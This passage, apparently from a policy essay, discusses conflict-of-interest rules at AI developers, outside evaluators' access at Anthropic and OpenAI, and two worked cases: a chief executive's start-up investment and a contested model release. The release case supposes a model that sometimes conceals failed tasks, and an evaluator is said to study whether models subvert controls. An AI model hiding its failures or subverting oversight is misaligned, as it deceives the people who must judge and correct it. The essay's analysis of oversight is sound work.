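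The hearing takes time and may reveal a deal to competitors. An arbitrator can work faster and in private, but private rulings do not help other companies, and the parties usually pay the arbitrator. The Texas law is too recent for anyone to know whether early rulings improve deals.

To reduce the risk of a one-sided hearing, the court could appoint a lawyer, paid by the company, to argue against it. The ruling could also lapse if a member's interests changed.

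An advance ruling suits supplier contracts better than model releases. A judge can examine who owns shares in a chip maker, but would struggle to decide within days whether a new model raises a safety issue. A standing panel of experts, like the one OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on to verify any declaration of AGI, could decide faster.

### Publication of the policy and yearly counts

The company would publish its full conflict policy. Each year, it would also report how many interests were disclosed, how many matters were classified as conflicts, how many were cleared and how many findings were later reversed. OpenAI could add the number of decisions that its SSC reviewed as safety and security issues.

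Not For Private Gain asks OpenAI for much of the background to such counts, including which directors the board considers independent, what standard it applies, and who sits on the committees reserved for independent directors. It also asks for examples of conflicts between directors' duties to the nonprofit and to the public benefit corporation (PBC), and what the directors decided. Outsiders would probably learn more from those examples than from the totals.

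Insider deals dropped at S&P 1500 companies that disclosed their review policies, which is some evidence for publishing these policies. Publishing a policy costs almost nothing, but it lets insiders see where the thresholds are.

A company that reports no conflicts may have none, or its determining body may never find any. Reporting every stage makes it easier to tell which. Readers would question the determining body if it found no conflicts among sixty disclosed interests, and they would question the disclosure process if a company full of investors reported no interests at all.

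### Who chooses the determining body?

If a friendly board might wrongly clear its chief executive, it might also appoint friendly people to judge him. An outsider could appoint them instead, but the outsider could have loyalties too, and someone would have to choose the outsider. Adding more appointers never guarantees a perfectly neutral judge. Courts can't guarantee one either, but they are still useful because judges seldom depend on the people in front of them. A company can aim for this independence, if not perfect neutrality, in three main ways.

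Fixed terms weaken an insider's influence over members after they are appointed. A member with a single six-year term, removable only for misconduct, gains little by pleasing the chief executive. But fixed terms do not affect who is appointed, and a poor choice stays for six years. Staggering the terms would make it harder for one chief executive to choose every member.

A court or a state attorney general could appoint one member of a three-person body, so that insiders do not choose all three. That appointer might pick someone who knows little about AI, and attorneys general are politicians with their own interests. Even so, one outside member would make it difficult for the other two to clear a colleague quietly.

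The fees matter as well as the appointment, as AI developers have found with outside evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence as one requirement for evaluators and rules out holding equity in the company under evaluation. Yet according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it and has said that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest $1 billion or more over five years, and acknowledges that no settled funding system exists.

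Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. He cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. He also argues that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. The second argument seems stronger, because METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic despite these social ties, but it could not stay in the building if Anthropic asked it to leave.

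Using several independent triggers does not depend on finding one trustworthy body. In the invented example, the determining body recognised 60% of the 80 disclosed conflicts. Suppose a second body caught 40% of those the first missed, and a staff channel caught 30% of the rest. The three together would find about 67 of the 80 conflicts instead of 48. If the company then handled 90% of them properly, it would protect about 60 of the original 100 decisions, up from 43.

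That arithmetic holds only if each trigger has its own source of information. If all three rely on the same summary from the general counsel, they will tend to miss the same conflicts, and the improvement could be close to zero. More triggers also produce more false alarms. If each of the three wrongly flagged 3% of the 900 ordinary decisions, independently of the others, the company would have about 79 needless reviews, compared with 27 with a single trigger.

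Lévesque's report for the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, gives a reason to prefer outside help. She treats enforcing a company's mission as separate from choosing its legal structure. In her view, developers favor financial interest partly because building AI takes so much outside money. Anthropic, for instance, had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

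If she is right, a new internal committee would come under the same pressure as the board, however carefully the company wrote its terms. Her argument applies more to mission conflicts than to private ones. A developer short of money has a strong reason to stop its chief executive from overpaying his own start-up, so investors and the determining body would want the same thing.

### What outside evaluators can see

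An evaluator who already works inside an AI developer might seem the obvious person to sample its log. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit outsiders with access like an employee's. The terms they have since published differ:

- Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).
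- Six people from the research group Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI, studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)).
- The nonprofit lab Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, under terms it set out in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

OpenAI also chose METR and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models.

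Evaluators can have conflicts of interest too, and OpenAI helps decide what counts as one even though it is the company being assessed. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI must approve each person it sends and can screen them for conflicts. Screening makes sense for someone who owns shares in a competitor, but it could also keep out a well-informed critic, and nobody outside would know unless Transluce published the refusals. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. The choice of Goodfire raises a related question, because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

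If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, the dispute goes to OpenAI's contact person and then to its executives and the SSC. Transluce can also go directly to the SSC, which will receive Transluce's complete findings. The committee will therefore get information that OpenAI's managers did not write, though only about alignment tests. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

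Evaluators may not hear about an unflagged problem from staff. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee outside an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from staff conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

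The redaction terms are better than a simple veto. Anthropic can remove material only in categories set in advance, but it decides what material falls into them. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. It can ask Transluce to remove non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use. All three evaluators can tell readers when redactions affect their conclusions.

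METR's first assessment under Anthropic's terms shows how much a company can still withhold. METR published its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. That may be a good reason, but readers have to trust how METR reached its conclusions from the evidence. An outsider who sampled a conflict log on the same terms could publish the number of doubtful findings, but the company might remove the facts of each one.

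*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. This delay is sensible for a security hole. If the evaluators find a conflict of interest, however, the company could use the time to change the classification, so the published result should include the original classification.

None of the published terms gives an evaluator the right to see how a board classifies decisions. OpenAI's list of what it may share includes models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documents, but not board minutes, conflict findings or the SSC's agenda. Anthropic describes embedded evaluation more broadly, including the ability to "follow the decisions that govern how those models are built and deployed". An evaluator might therefore learn how Anthropic classified a release, but probably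 not how it classified a contract with a director's firm. Both companies could fix this by adding the log to what their terms let evaluators read.

### An investment in the chief executive's start-up

Suppose the chief executive of an AI developer owns 20% of a battery company valued at $2 billion, and thinks the developer should invest $300 million in it. The developer's president owns 1%. Under the rules above, the proposal would go through these steps:

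1. The chief executive writes to the determining body's lawyer before he discusses the idea with staff or the battery company. His stake is on the list, so the matter starts as a presumed conflict.
2. The lawyer checks the register of interests and finds the president's stake, worth $20 million. Both of them leave the matter.
3. The determining body, which neither of them appointed, confirms the conflict. It could clear the president in writing, but would have to explain why $20 million would not influence her.
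4. A special committee with its own bankers asks whether the developer needs to invest in batteries at all, and only then considers this company. The chief executive answers its questions in writing.
5. Staff who study the proposal report to the committee until it decides. An information wall covers both insiders and their assistants.
6. If the committee wants to proceed, it asks a court to confirm that its members are disinterested. The company counts the case in its yearly figures.

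The chief executive could still influence the outcome before he writes to the lawyer. He might spend months telling colleagues that the developer will run short of power, which could be true, so that batteries are already central to the company's strategy by the time the committee looks at it. To guard against this, the committee could ask who first proposed that strategy and whether anyone had compared the alternatives.

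He could also change the form of the deal by suggesting an option to buy batteries in five years instead of an investment. That option could help the start-up raise money, as OpenAI's power agreement may have helped Helion, so the list has to cover every kind of agreement. Even then, it would not cover him asking one of the developer's own investors to back the start-up, as Altman reportedly asked SoftBank to back Helion, unless the policy also required executives to report such requests.

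Information walls are also temporary. The analysts who advised against the investment know they will report to the chief executive again the following month. Having the committee review their pay that year would protect them a little.

### A release with a competitor close behind

Suppose OpenAI's safety staff find that a finished model sometimes conceals failed tasks, and they want six more weeks to work on it. A competitor will probably launch within two weeks, and the staff's delay would cost OpenAI $1 billion in revenue. Recusal can't solve this, so the rules would have to work through the classification:

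1. A release is on the list, so it counts as a safety decision unless the determining body clears it in writing. A product manager cannot call it routine.
2. The safety staff send their results to the PBC's board and the SSC at the same time, so neither has to rely on the other's summary.
3. Any director with a private benefit, such as shares in the data centre company that will run the model, leaves. Directors who own only OpenAI stock stay.
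4. The remaining directors consider only the mission, as OpenAI's agreement with California requires for safety and security issues, and record their reasons.
5. The SSC approves the release, requires safeguards or halts it.
6. An outside evaluator can later read the classification and the reasons in the log.

An executive who wants the earlier date could call the release a "preview" for five million users or an "update" to an existing model. Either may carry the same risk as a release, so the list should refer to what the model can do and how many people can use it. The executive could also announce a date and sign up customers before the tests finish. A delay would then look like a broken promise by the time the SSC met, so the presumption should apply when somebody proposes a date.

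He could also argue that if OpenAI waits, a less careful competitor will win the users and humanity will be worse off. This might be true, and directors who think only of the mission should consider it. They could test it by asking whether he would still want to launch early if the competitor were just as careful, or if the delay cost OpenAI nothing. If his answer changed only in the second case, his main concern was probably revenue.

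The same procedure would achieve less at Anthropic, which has no mission-only duty. Two trustees could force a two-week pause, but relabeling the decision would not change what the directors may consider after the pause.
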